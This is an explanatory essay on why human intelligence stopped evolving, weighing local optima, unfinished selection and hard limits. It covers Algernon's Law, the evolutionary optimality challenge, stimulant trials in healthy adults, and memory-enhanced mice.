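# Why evolution did not make humans smarter: local optimum or hard ceiling

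## Three possible reasons why humans are not smarter

Humans and the great apes descend from common ancestors, but a human brain now has about three times the volume of an ape's. Biologists explain most of that growth by natural selection, which spreads inherited traits that help individuals survive and raise young. Intelligence ought to have kept spreading this way, since it helps with finding food, making tools, avoiding danger and dealing with other people. It is therefore puzzling that the process stopped where it did. Most people can hold only a few items in mind at once and forget most of what they read, and there is no obvious biological reason why a species could not do better.

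Greater intelligence may have had more disadvantages than advantages for our ancestors. Selection may have favoured greater intelligence but not yet produced it. Or thinking may have a limit that no brain can pass.

### Wallace's opposite puzzle

In 1869 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, asked instead why humans were already so clever. In *Sir Charles Lyell on Geological Climates and the Origin of Species*, an anonymous review of geology books, he claimed that natural selection could have given early humans only "a brain a little superior to that of an ape". He set out his full case a year later in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*.

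Wallace argued that natural selection builds an organ only in proportion to its present use and cannot prepare for the future. By his averages, the brain volumes of great apes, of the foraging peoples he called "savages" and of Europeans were in the ratio 10 to 26 to 32. He considered prehistoric skulls much like modern ones, and put the brain of the Neanderthal specimen at no less than 75 cubic inches (about 1,230 cubic centimetres), close to the average for Australians of his time. Yet he described foragers as getting by with little more forethought than a fox that buries its spare food. He concluded that the human brain had developed before it was needed, and that a "Higher Intelligence" had steered human evolution, much as farmers steer the breeding of wheat and dairy cows.

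Wallace's argument relied on the racial ranking of its day, which was false. He admitted that some of his lowest averages came from few skulls, and his own list included an Australian skull of 104.5 cubic inches, well above the 94 he gave as the average for his top-ranked group, the "Teutonic family". He thought foragers had mental ability they did not use, so his argument depended on his claim that a forager's life requires little thought.

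Darwin was uneasy about Wallace's review before he read it. "I hope you have not murdered too completely your own & my child," he wrote to Wallace on 27 March 1869. After reading it, he wrote on 14 April that he differed "grievously" and saw no need for any additional cause in the case of humans. He later pointed out that foragers had made weapons, traps and boats, developed language, and used fire to turn tough or poisonous roots into food. These achievements took observation, memory and reasoning, and they helped people stay alive.

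The psychologist Steven Pinker updated this reply in *The cognitive niche* (2010), proposing that human intelligence is an adaptation to a way of life that depends on knowledge and cooperation. Plants and animals evolve defences over many generations, but Pinker argues that a reasoning forager can get round them within a lifetime, using traps, coordinated drives of game and ways of removing toxins from plants. This would explain practical reasoning but not mathematics or law, which no forager practised. To explain those, Pinker also proposes that people use metaphor to extend abilities that evolved for handling objects and companions, and combine these abilities to deal with abstract subjects. On this view a talent for algebra is a by-product, so it could have arisen without being useful on the savannah. Neither hypothesis has been confirmed, though Pinker thinks that statistical traces of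 selection in the human genome could in principle be used to test them.

Why humans are not smarter is a puzzle only if Darwin was right that intelligence helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If Wallace had been right that they had more brainpower than they could use, there would be no need to explain why they did not evolve more.

### What "smarter" means

"Smarter" here means better at solving problems in general, which includes reasoning, planning, learning from experience and making sense of unfamiliar situations. Psychologists measure this ability with tests, and people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on every other kind. The psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 sets of test results and found in each a general component that accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021, *Genetic variation,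 brain, and intelligence differences*). Researchers call this component *g*, but they do not know what produces it.

What intelligence tests measure seems to matter for survival, at least today. Deary and colleagues report that scoring 15 points (one standard deviation) higher in youth is associated with a 20–25% lower risk of death and several major illnesses over the following decades. The people in those studies had schools, hospitals and cigarettes, so we can't infer from this figure how much 15 points would have helped a hunter-gatherer. Deary and colleagues also stress that the tests leave out much of what makes people differ from one another. And because the tests rank people against other people, a statement such as "twice as intelligent as a Neanderthal" has no clear meaning on their scale.

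Researchers who study human evolution often use brain size as a measure of intelligence because skulls preserve it. Wallace trusted this measure and believed that great men always had heads far above the average size. Brain scans support a much weaker link. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Brain volume thus accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, and people whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average would score about 3.6 points higher on average. Even this may be a little too high, since studies that found a strong link were more likely to be published. However, these studies compared only humans with one another, and the threefold difference in brain size between apes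 and humans lies far outside the range they cover. Brain size can therefore be a poor guide to which of two people is smarter and still be a fair guide to large changes over long periods.

### How selection works

An individual's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it is expected to leave. Strength, health and intelligence matter to fitness only through their effect on that number. A gene variant's selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportional advantage or disadvantage in fitness that it gives its carriers. If carriers leave 2.1 surviving children on average and everyone else leaves 2.0, then *s* is 0.05.

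Selection also needs heritable variation, meaning that people differ and pass some of the difference to their children through genes. Intelligence meets this condition. Deary and colleagues report that genetic differences explain about half of the variation in test scores in twin and family studies, and that common DNA variants explain 20–30% in DNA studies of unrelated people. Intelligence is a polygenic trait, influenced by thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect.

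A standard formula, the breeder's equation, links these quantities:

R = h² × S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is the amount by which parents, weighted by how many children they have, exceed their generation's average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from additive genetic effects, and R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If parents average one IQ point above their generation and h² is 0.5, their children's generation gains half a point. A hundred generations would add 50 points if heritability and selection stayed constant. Modern heritabilities may not hold for the distant past, and real populations never keep such steady conditions. Still, a modest but persistent reproductive advantage for smarter parents should have raised the average a lot, which is why it is puzzling that humans are not smarter.

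Different forms of selection leave different traces. Directional selection pushes a trait one way, as when a drying climate favours plants that store water better. Stabilizing selection keeps a trait near a middle value. For example, very small and very large babies both die more often than babies of ordinary weight. Relative selection favours individuals that outdo their rivals, whatever the absolute level of the trait. Forest trees grow tall because their neighbours do, and every tree would save wood if they all stayed short.

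Wallace knew that selection produces only relative perfection, and concluded that it advances a creature, compared with its fellows, "only just so much beyond them as to enable it to survive". But its fellows improve too, so the level needed to survive rises. When the rivals are other people, no fixed level of intelligence is enough. Several accounts of human evolution build on this. The Machiavellian-intelligence hypothesis, defined in the glossary of the 2026 review *Through Time and Across Traits*, traces human cognition to the demands of alliance, manipulation and deception within groups. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* repeats Wallace's observation that human intelligence seems to go far beyond the needs of a savannah habitat, and offers competition for mates as the explanation. Such accounts can explain why humans became so clever, but they make it harder to explain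 why humans did not become cleverer still, since competition between rivals should keep favouring intelligence until the disadvantages of the next improvement outweigh the benefit of winning.

### A landscape with a trap in it

Biologists use a fitness landscape to think about benefits and costs together. Each possible design of an organism is a place on a map, and the height of the ground there is the fitness of that design. A simple example has nine imaginary brain designs, each slightly better at solving problems than the one before, with invented fitness figures. In this example, a mutation can turn a design only into one of its immediate neighbours.

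| Brain design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving children per person | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

A population that starts at design 2 will climb to design 4, because each step leaves more children than the last, but it will stop there. A mutant with design 5 is smarter than the others, but it needs more food, say, and leaves 2.0 children where they leave 2.1. Its *s* is about −0.05, and its line dies out. Design 9 would beat every other design on the map, but reaching it requires passing through designs 5, 6 and 7, which all do worse than design 4. Design 4 is a local optimum because every small available change makes it worse, although some larger change would make it better.

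The line of nine designs makes the trap look harder to escape than it may be in nature. A real genome can change in thousands of directions, and some may lead around a dip. The heights also shift whenever food, climate or rivals change.

### The three answers

If human intelligence is at a local optimum, our ancestors were at design 4. Greater intelligence was possible, but they would have left fewer children because of its higher energy needs, more dangerous births or the loss of some other ability. The psychology paper *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already* takes this view, describing the mind as a "delicate balance" among the constraints under which it evolved. The Algernon argument, which holds that any simple boost to intelligence without drawbacks would already have spread, also fits this view. The drawbacks of greater intelligence depended on ancestral conditions. If food became so plentiful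 that design 5 left 2.2 children, design 4 would no longer be the optimum.

The second possibility is that humans had not yet reached a local optimum. Slightly smarter humans would have left more children, but evolution had not yet taken that step. The conditions that rewarded high intelligence may have arisen too recently, or the advantage may have been too small. If slightly smarter people averaged 2.0001 children and everyone else averaged 2.0000, genetic drift, the random change in how common gene variants are from one generation to the next, could outweigh the advantage in a small population. This explanation does not require greater intelligence to have had large drawbacks.

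The third possible reason is that no smarter design exists, whatever resources it might use, so human cognition is at or near a hard ceiling. This could be a claim about neurons inside a skull or about any mind, whatever it is made of. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports research suggesting that adding neurons or speeding up their signals would soon run into physical limits, because neurons communicate through noisy chemical exchanges and suppressing noise takes energy. Such a limit would apply to people, birds and porpoises, but not necessarily to a mind made of something else. Only the broader claim would mean that nothing much smarter than a human can exist.

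Ordinary human variation constrains both versions. Wallace cited Francis Galton's finding that the best mathematics candidates at Cambridge often scored more than thirty times as many marks as those at the bottom of the honours list. Marks are a crude measure, but a spread that wide means any ceiling must be at or above the level of the best human minds, so a ceiling alone cannot explain why the average person is no smarter.

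The answers make different predictions about evidence that researchers can collect:

| Answer | Does selection still move the trait? | Do gains carry costs? | Does lifting a cost allow gains? | Do differently built minds go further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimum | No, while conditions stay the same | Yes, in survival, fertility or another ability | Yes | Yes, where their design avoids the cost |
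| Unfinished climb | Yes, upward, though perhaps too slowly to detect | Only costs smaller than the benefit | Not needed, since gains are available anyway | Yes, if selection on them was stronger or lasted longer |
| Ceiling on neurons in a skull | No, whatever the pressure | Yes, rising steeply near the limit | No | Yes, if they do not consist of neurons in a skull |
| Ceiling on any mind | No, whatever the pressure | Yes, rising steeply near the limit | No | No |

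A trait can stop changing at either a local optimum or a hard ceiling, so a period without change in the fossil record isn't enough to distinguish the two. A better test is to remove a drawback of greater intelligence. If animals can support smarter brains when they have more food and easier births, then a trade-off was limiting their intelligence, not a hard ceiling. Different explanations can also apply to different abilities. For example, eyesight might be close to a physical limit, while memory is at a compromise and abstract reasoning is still improving.

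## The Algernon argument and the evolutionary optimality challenge

The best-known argument that evolution has already used up the easy ways of making people smarter comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's web page *Algernon's Law* (1996, revised 1999), which set out ideas for raising intelligence with surgery and implants. It began with a warning: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse called Algernon, and then a man, highly intelligent, but the gains soon fade and the mouse dies. Yudkowsky used "an Algernon" to mean any person whose mental enhancement has a drawback.

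Yudkowsky reasoned that because the brain had expanded enormously in a short time, most of its mechanisms had to be young, and he expected few of them to depend on one another so heavily that further change would be difficult. Yet he thought the major mutations had already occurred, and that the most evolution could still manage was "a slow, upward crawl" of average IQ. Any simple mutation that could still raise intelligence a great deal must therefore have side effects that outweigh the gain. On this view, the brain is at a local optimum with respect to large, easy changes, but its climb is unfinished because small gains continue.

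A year later, in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1997) described the kinds of drawback he had in mind. He was replying to a mailing-list discussion of nootropics, which are drugs and supplements taken to improve thinking. An enhancement might make a person lose interest in having children, or provoke a mob to kill them. It might run into a biological limit, such as a head too wide for the birth canal. Or it might strengthen one mental ability at the expense of another, which he considered the most important case. He wanted the drawback to be inherent in the benefit. A side effect of only one particular drug does not explain why evolution hasn't produced the same benefit without it.

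To illustrate the trade-off between abilities, he imagined a brain that solves problems by searching a branching tree of possibilities. With two options at every step, looking ten steps ahead takes about 1,000 neurons (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and looking eleven steps ahead takes twice as many. Giving one ability all the neurons of an equally large neighbour would therefore let the brain search only 10% further ahead, and the neighbouring ability would be lost. The model is hypothetical, and extra neurons may help much more in a real brain, but it shows how diverting resources to one ability could do more harm than good.

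Yudkowsky never meant the law to be absolute. In 1997 he also called it a guideline and compared it to Murphy's Law, which engineers know is not literally true but is dangerous to ignore. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: improvement via evolution*, another mailing-list reply, gave a softer version: "Any simple attempted enhancement to human intelligence is probably a net evolutionary disadvantage." He applied it only to changes that a single mutation or an obvious series of small steps could produce, and that had been easily possible for a long time. He exempted any complex mutation that had become possible only recently and might well not have happened in the last 50,000 years.

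People who cite the law do not always keep to one version. The web article *What is Algernon's Law?* complains that some people apply it to every kind of biological enhancement and others only to intelligence, and that some treat it as strict and others as a rule of thumb. The article compares this to a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Much of the disagreement about the law comes from these shifting versions, so it helps to work out what each qualifier in the 1996 wording contributes.

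### What "simple", "major" and "net" contribute

A change is simple if one mutation could produce it, or a series of mutations that each help on their own. A change that needs two mutations at once is far rarer, as a rough calculation shows. A newborn carries around 60 new mutations, and the genome has about 3 billion positions, each of which can change to three other letters. In a population with 10,000 births per generation, any particular one-letter change would appear on average once in 15,000 generations, or roughly 400,000 years. Two particular changes would appear together in the same newborn about once in two trillion generations. They could still accumulate one after the other, but only if the first did not harm its carriers before the second appeared.

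Single changes have therefore had chances to spread that combinations have not. But even a very useful mutation can easily disappear by chance if it appears only a handful of times. The argument is strongest for changes that many different mutations can produce. For example, hundreds of mutations can weaken a given gene, so if weakening one gene made people much smarter with no drawbacks, that change would have had many chances to spread.

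The law covers only major gains in intelligence because selection spreads large advantages quickly, while drift can erase tiny ones. But a major gain in intelligence need not be a major gain in fitness. A variant that added ten IQ points might have made little difference to how many children a forager raised, so it could be rare today without having any drawback. The law therefore also depends on the assumption that intelligence mattered a good deal to survival and reproduction.

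"Net" refers to fitness, so a variant that gave its carriers an excellent memory and 2% fewer children would be a net disadvantage, even if every carrier was glad to have it. In the 1997 discussion, list member Michael Bowling objected that harm to his genes was not harm to him. His objection is compatible with the law, and Yudkowsky himself hoped to create specialists who would accept weaker general abilities in exchange for one extraordinary talent.

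### The argument as three premises

With the terms explained, the argument concerns some imagined improvement to human intelligence and makes three claims about it:

1. **Reachability:** mutations could have produced the improvement one step at a time, without any step making its carriers worse off.
2. **Benefit:** the improvement would have raised fitness in the ancestral environment after subtracting all its costs.
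3. **Time:** selection was strong enough, and lasted long enough, to spread the improvement through the population.

If all three premises were true, nearly everyone would already have the improvement. People don't have it, so at least one premise must be false, but the argument doesn't show which. Under Algernon's Law, the false premise is that the improvement was beneficial, because a simple change should have been reachable and a major one should have spread in the time available. Anyone who thinks a particular enhancement could work has to explain which premise fails and why the enhancement could still be good for people now.

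### Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned this reasoning into a method for judging proposed enhancements. Sandberg had written in the 1997 discussion that a nootropic with benefits and no side effects was very unlikely. Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008) asks of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They called this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. They defined an enhancement as anything that improves a part of the body or mind beyond its normal healthy range, which includes changes of doubtful benefit, such as sweat glands that produce more sweat. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) limits the question to beneficial enhancements and gives three families of answers: altered trade-offs, evolutionary incapacity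 and value discordance.

An altered trade-off is one in which the drawbacks used to outweigh the benefit but may no longer do so. The chapter's main examples are the brain's need for energy and the width of the birth canal, since many people now have plentiful food and access to caesarean sections. The chapter also considers attention. A forager had to notice predators and enemies at the edge of vision, while an office worker may need to look at a spreadsheet for hours. Methylphenidate and amphetamine help people concentrate but make them less relaxed and watchful. Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about modafinil and caffeine, which keep people awake. Sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy, so nobody can be confident that the reasons for needing it have gone away.

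Evolutionary incapacity covers improvements that would have helped our ancestors but that evolution could not produce, or had not yet produced. Bostrom and colleagues divide it into three kinds:

- **Fundamental inability.** Evolution probably could not have produced silicon chips to assist neurons. It isn't enough, however, for the particular device to be out of reach. If neurons could have achieved the same effect in another way, we still need to know why they haven't.
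- **Local optima.** The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the incidence of diarrhoea in childhood and may protect the developing brain. A better design would have the early benefits without the later harm, and the chapter suggests that medicine might one day add the variant for early life and silence it afterwards. The human appendix shows the trap more plainly. Smaller appendices are more likely to become inflamed, so evolution may be unable to remove the organ by shrinking it gradually.
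- **Lags.** Some useful variants may still be spreading, since a variant that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it. The chapter's cognitive example is a pair of 2005 studies reporting strong recent selection on genes involved in brain development. Strong selection on such a gene would not show that the favoured variant made anyone smarter. Its case of lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk as an adult, is more secure. The trait has spread over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, and about 35% of adults now have it.

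Value discordance arises because people care about things other than leaving descendants. Contraception is the clearest case, since natural selection would not favour an easy way to avoid having children. Bostrom and colleagues give the cognitive example of a pill that improves long-term memory. If neither an altered trade-off nor an incapacity explains why our memories are not already better, they expect the pill to have some effect that lowers fitness. Someone who can identify that effect can decide whether a better memory is worth it. If nobody can think of a plausible effect, they recommend being wary, because the unknown effect might be a serious illness that appears years later. They mention a strain of engineered mice that had better memory but was also more sensitive to pain.

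Each answer to the challenge denies one of the three premises, and each fits a different explanation of why humans are not smarter:

| Answer to the challenge | Premise it denies | Explanation of human intelligence it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Altered trade-off | Benefit, under ancestral conditions | Local optimum that may have moved since |
| Fundamental inability | Reachability | Ceiling on brains made of neurons, if neurons have no other route to the same effect |
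| Local optimum | Reachability, because the steps in between lower fitness | Local optimum |
| Lag | Time | Unfinished climb |
| Value discordance | Benefit, perhaps even today | Local optimum for fitness, though not for what people want |

A good answer from the list removes one reason for pessimism about an enhancement, but the drug or gene may still fail for ordinary medical reasons. If the challenge goes unanswered because people don't know enough about the trait's evolution, Bostrom and colleagues recommend caution but allow that good trial results could outweigh it. If people understand the evolution well and it suggests that the change would be harmful, there is strong reason to expect the change to fail or backfire.

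### Supplements and research funding

In *Algernon's Law* (2013), the writer Gwern Branwen used the argument against the sellers and users of nootropics. He claimed that nothing can add 20 points to the underlying intelligence of a bright, healthy young adult with an IQ in the 130s. Many supplements are supposed to work by increasing acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. The brain already makes acetylcholine and an enzyme that breaks it down, so a mutation that weakened the enzyme would also raise the level. If more acetylcholine were simply better, people would probably already have more.

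He made exceptions for supplements that met the challenge. He took melatonin, a hormone that helps people fall asleep, because electric light is a recent change in the human environment, and vitamin D because people now spend less time in the sun.

He also doubted reports that mental exercises raise intelligence. In dual n-back, a memory exercise, players keep track of squares that move around a grid. Gwern argued that this is close to practising the grid puzzles in some intelligence tests, and cited a 2013 study by Colom and colleagues that found gains on individual tests but none in the general ability behind them. He compared a high score after such training to a high reading on a thermometer dipped in hot water, which doesn't mean that the patient has a fever.

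We would expect these failures if Algernon's Law were true, but they are weak evidence for it. Most drug research aims to treat illness, so healthy people may lack such a pill partly because few researchers have looked for one. These pills would also fail if human intelligence were at a hard ceiling.

Jan Brauner raised a different objection in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* (2019), posted on a forum for effective altruists, people who look for the most useful ways to spend money on doing good. He was answering people who used the argument to dismiss all research on cognitive enhancement. In his summary, they reasoned that higher cognitive performance is better, so evolution has already optimised it, which makes simple changes to brain chemistry unlikely to help and research on them a poor use of money. Brauner replied that iodine supplements and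 coffee both seem to work, and cited Bostrom and Sandberg's three families of answers as reasons why other enhancements might too.

The Algernon argument is weakest in assuming that evolution would already have made any change that improves thinking, because selection optimises fitness rather than thinking ability. Once the argument accounts for drawbacks that reduced fitness, it no longer gives a reason to abandon research on cognitive enhancement. Researchers can use it to choose what to study, starting with changes whose past drawbacks have disappeared.

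### Why the argument does not show a ceiling

Algernon's Law is the claim that greater intelligence comes with drawbacks, so it assumes that smarter brains are possible. The argument can show at most that humans were at a local optimum under ancestral conditions, and even this requires independent reasons to believe that evolution could have reached an improvement and had enough time to do so. Where those reasons are weak, an unfinished evolutionary process explains the absence of an improvement just as well.

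The law also covers only simple changes. Yudkowsky thought engineers could design packages of modifications that were harmful individually but beneficial together, which evolution would need ages to assemble. In the imaginary landscape of nine brain designs, this would mean going straight from design 4 to design 9. The law gives no reason to think such packages are impossible, and it doesn't indicate how much smarter they could make us.

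The thousands of common variants that each shift test scores slightly are a harder case. Each is simple but not major, so the 1996 wording does not cover them. The 2002 wording covers improvements with an obvious incremental path, and combining many small variants seems to be such a path. If the variants that raise intelligence had no drawbacks, selection should have been making them more common, at least where their effects on fitness were large enough to overcome chance. Checking this requires genetic data.

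Some philosophers reject the whole approach because evolution often produces poor designs. Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan argued in 2011 that the challenge assumes organisms are close to optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that their method is to look for the ways evolution falls short. Someone who overrates evolution will also raise too many objections to enhancements, so a proposal that survives those objections deserves more confidence.

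This defends the method well when it approves an enhancement, but not when it rejects one, because overrating evolution produces false alarms. Inferring a hidden drawback from humans not being smarter relies on this kind of rejection, so Powell and Buchanan's criticism is stronger against Algernon's Law than against the challenge as a guide for medicine.

### Iodine, writing and penicillin

The Algernon argument seems to prove too much, because the same reasoning would rule out the benefits of iodized salt, which plainly exist. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, and a shortage during pregnancy can damage a child's brain. Adding a little to salt is simple and cheap, and can make a large difference to intelligence where the diet lacks it.

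A commenter on Brauner's post replied that giving people iodine is like repairing a broken machine, which is little evidence of how easily one could improve a working one. Brauner called this mostly semantics, since people may have other deficiencies that nobody has noticed. The commenter's logic is right, because no mutation can create iodine and the reachability premise therefore fails. But Brauner is right about the practical consequence, since researchers who assumed that healthy-looking people had nothing left to gain could miss an unknown deficiency.

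Writing has extended human memory and reasoning far more than any drug, without changing the brain's biology. Yudkowsky applied Algernon's law only to the mind's hardware, not its software. He granted that "science and Socrates count for quite a bit", but thought there were limits to what people could achieve by changing the contents of the mind. Writing is therefore not a counterexample to the law, since a single mutation could not have supplied an alphabet, teachers and a community of readers. But the distinction also makes the law narrower than it first sounds, because a simple invention could still make people much better at solving problems.

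Penicillin is a counterexample to the same reasoning outside the brain. It is a simple chemical that kills bacteria without harming the patient, yet humans never evolved to make it, although animals have been fighting bacteria for hundreds of millions of years. The mould that makes penicillin uses several enzymes that human cells lack, and a lineage that evolved only some of them would gain nothing. Bacteria would also evolve resistance if every human produced the drug all the time, as many have since doctors began to use it. This reply to the argument is weaker for most nootropics, because they act on chemical systems the brain already has, which ordinary mutations could adjust.

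These replies raise a different worry, that the argument is unfalsifiable. A defender can treat a failed enhancement as confirming the law, and can respond to a successful one by looking for an escape or supposing that it has a hidden drawback. Yudkowsky accepted that only explanations of particular enhancements were hypotheses, not the guideline as a whole. For example, researchers can use measurements to test the claim that a drug improves attention by using more energy.

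Measuring the loss of fitness is much harder. Suppose a pill reduced the number of surviving children from 2.00 to 1.98 on average. A gene variant with the same effect would fall to less than 1% of its original frequency relative to its rival over 500 generations. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need more than 75,000 people in each group, if family sizes vary about as much as chance alone would make them. It would also have to follow them until they had finished having children. Even then it would measure fitness in modern conditions, not the ancestral ones the law is about.

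A convincing counterexample would be a treatment that gave healthy, rested and well-fed adults a large and lasting gain in reasoning, acted in a way that a simple mutation could copy, and had no effect that would have harmed a forager. The mutation equivalent to one such treatment might simply never have arisen, but several such treatments would make it hard to believe that trade-offs kept our ancestors from becoming smarter.

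## Smart drugs and memory-enhanced mice

Researchers can test whether improving cognition has drawbacks by enhancing one part of it, with a drug or an added gene, and checking whether anything gets worse. *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*, a 2011 paper by the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig on drugs meant to improve thinking, argues that natural selection settles on compromises, so a change in any direction tends to do harm in one of two ways. More of an ability such as concentration may help with a given task only up to a point, or a gain in one ability may weaken another that is needed for different tasks.

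### How long to stay on one goal

To illustrate the trade-off within a task, Hills and Hertwig used a model of attention. Someone working on a goal has to decide when to give up and try something else. More time on the goal brings diminishing returns, but switching also takes time. Let F(t) be the payoff from spending t seconds on a goal, and T the number of seconds it takes to switch. The average payoff per second is then F(t)/(t + T), which is highest at the time t* that satisfies

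F′(t*) = F(t*) / (t* + T)

The left side is the current goal's rate of reward, and the right side is the average rate from moving between goals in the best way. Once the current goal's rate falls below the average, it is time to move on. Ecologists use the same rule to predict when an animal should leave a half-eaten berry bush.

Hills and Hertwig drew their example with F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and T = 5 seconds. They chose these values only to make the curve easy to see. The condition then simplifies to e^(0.6t) = 4 + 0.6t, which gives a t* of about 2.9 seconds.

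| Time on the goal | Payoff from the goal | Payoff per second | Loss compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of t* (1.5 s) | 0.58 | 0.090 | 14% |
| t* (2.9 s) | 0.83 | 0.104 | none |
| 10% longer (3.2 s) | 0.85 | 0.104 | 0.3% |
| Twice t* (5.8 s) | 0.97 | 0.090 | 14% |

A drug that makes people persist for longer should therefore help those who give up too early and harm those who already stop at about the right time. As the dose increased, performance would rise and then fall. The best time to stop also depends on the surroundings. If switching took 20 seconds, t* would be about 4.6 seconds, so a drug that was harmful in one setting could be useful in another.

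### Gains in one ability, losses in another

Hills and Hertwig's argument about trade-offs between abilities also relies on diminishing returns. If evolution has found the best balance between two abilities, then the gain from strengthening one is smaller than the resulting loss in the other. But this assumes that evolution has found that balance, which is part of what the evidence needs to show. The loss from a small step can also be tiny, like the 0.3% in the table, so a person could easily benefit overall if one ability matters much more to them than it did for reproductive success.

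The examples of side effects vary in strength. Caffeine is a clear case, since high doses make people anxious and clumsy with their hands. Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory seemed limitless to the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, complained that he couldn't remember faces because expressions kept changing, but he was only one man. People with high working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds, often miss their own name when it is spoken in a voice they are not following. But experimenters ask them to ignore that voice, so missing the name may just mean they are good at the task.

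In their most dramatic and least secure example, Hills and Hertwig wrote that selection over about 2,000 years had raised the average IQ of Ashkenazi Jews and, as a side effect, the rate of inherited disorders such as Tay-Sachs disease. Gregory Cochran, Jason Hardy and Henry Harpending published this hypothesis in 2006, and other researchers dispute it. Genetic drift in a population descended from few founders can also make harmful variants common. A direct test would compare the IQs of people who carry one copy of a disease variant with those of siblings who carry none, but Hills and Hertwig cited no such comparison.

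### Stimulants in healthy people

Hills and Hertwig cited two experiments that fit the upside-down U. In 2005 Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs. In 2009 Farah and colleagues found that amphetamine helped weaker performers and hurt stronger ones on a puzzle that involves finding a word that links several others. The 2025 review *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* also concludes that people with low initial scores gain the most.

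Smart drugs may fail to help high scorers because the test leaves them no room to improve. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* (2016), researchers found no effect on cognition over a wide range of doses, but participants had scored at or near the maximum on some tests even without the drug. The lack of improvement on those tests is therefore weak evidence that the brain has reached a limit.

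Bowman, Coghill and colleagues used a harder task in *Not so smart?* (2023). In the knapsack problem, people see 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and must choose the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. The 40 healthy adults found the best set only about half the time. Each came in four times, at least a week apart, and took a different treatment each time: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. The order varied between participants, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which capsule they had taken.

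The drugs made people work harder without making them more successful. People on methylphenidate spent about 29 seconds longer on each puzzle and moved items in or out about six more times. Dextroamphetamine had similar effects, but modafinil's were smaller and not statistically significant. The chance of finding the best set did not change significantly, and the value of the sets people chose fell slightly. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to less systematic thinking, because the first full knapsack people assembled shared fewer items with the best one.

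The attention model explains only part of this result. In the model, people who persist too long waste time but still get more out of the goal they are working on. Bowman's participants spent longer and got less, so their thinking must have gotten worse too.

Bowman and colleagues also reported that people who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa. For methylphenidate, the line through the results had a slope of only −0.13, so people who were well above average on the placebo were only slightly below it on the drug. The drug therefore came closer to erasing the differences between people than to reversing them. The people who benefited most from methylphenidate tended to benefit least from dextroamphetamine, although the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. The trial had only 40 participants, so these individual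 differences need to be confirmed in another trial.

An exam is closer to what students hope the drugs will help with. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, gave 75 students four short texts to study and an exam on them the next day. The average grade out of 10 was 6.4 for students who took only placebos, 6.6 for those who took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying and 7.0 for those who took it before the exam. These differences were not significant, and accounting for students' scores on a working-memory test did not change the result. The margin of error on the 0.6-point difference between the placebo and pre-exam groups is about 0.8 points either way, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

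Stimulants most consistently help people remember things later. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society* (2015), amphetamine and methylphenidate improve learning mainly on delayed tests. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues that found some effect of methylphenidate on memory but no significant effect on attention or planning. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (2020), researchers compared methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine with a placebo in men. Methylphenidate improved memory after 24 hours, caffeine improved sustained attention, and no other ability got worse. This counts against a strict trade-off between mental abilities, though the trial was a pilot study and could have missed small losses. It also couldn't detect harms that take longer to appear, such as dependence.

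Small gains that go mainly to people with the most room to improve fit a local optimum and a hard ceiling equally well.

### Mice that remember for longer

Experiments on mice can change the brain more precisely than smart drugs do. Learning depends partly on strengthening the connections between neurons that are active together. The NMDA receptor, a protein on the surface of neurons, helps detect this joint activity because it opens only when a signal arrives while the receiving neuron is already active. Receptors containing a component called NR2B let more current through, but mice make less NR2B as they mature. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues engineered mice that made extra NR2B in the forebrain.

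Flinn (2016) explains in *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory* that the engineered mice still recognised an object after three days, when normal mice had forgotten it. They also remembered a cage or sound linked to an electric shock better than normal mice did, even ten days later, and lost the fear faster once the shocks stopped. They found a hidden platform in a pool of cloudy water sooner than normal mice in the third and fourth sessions, but the normal mice then caught up.

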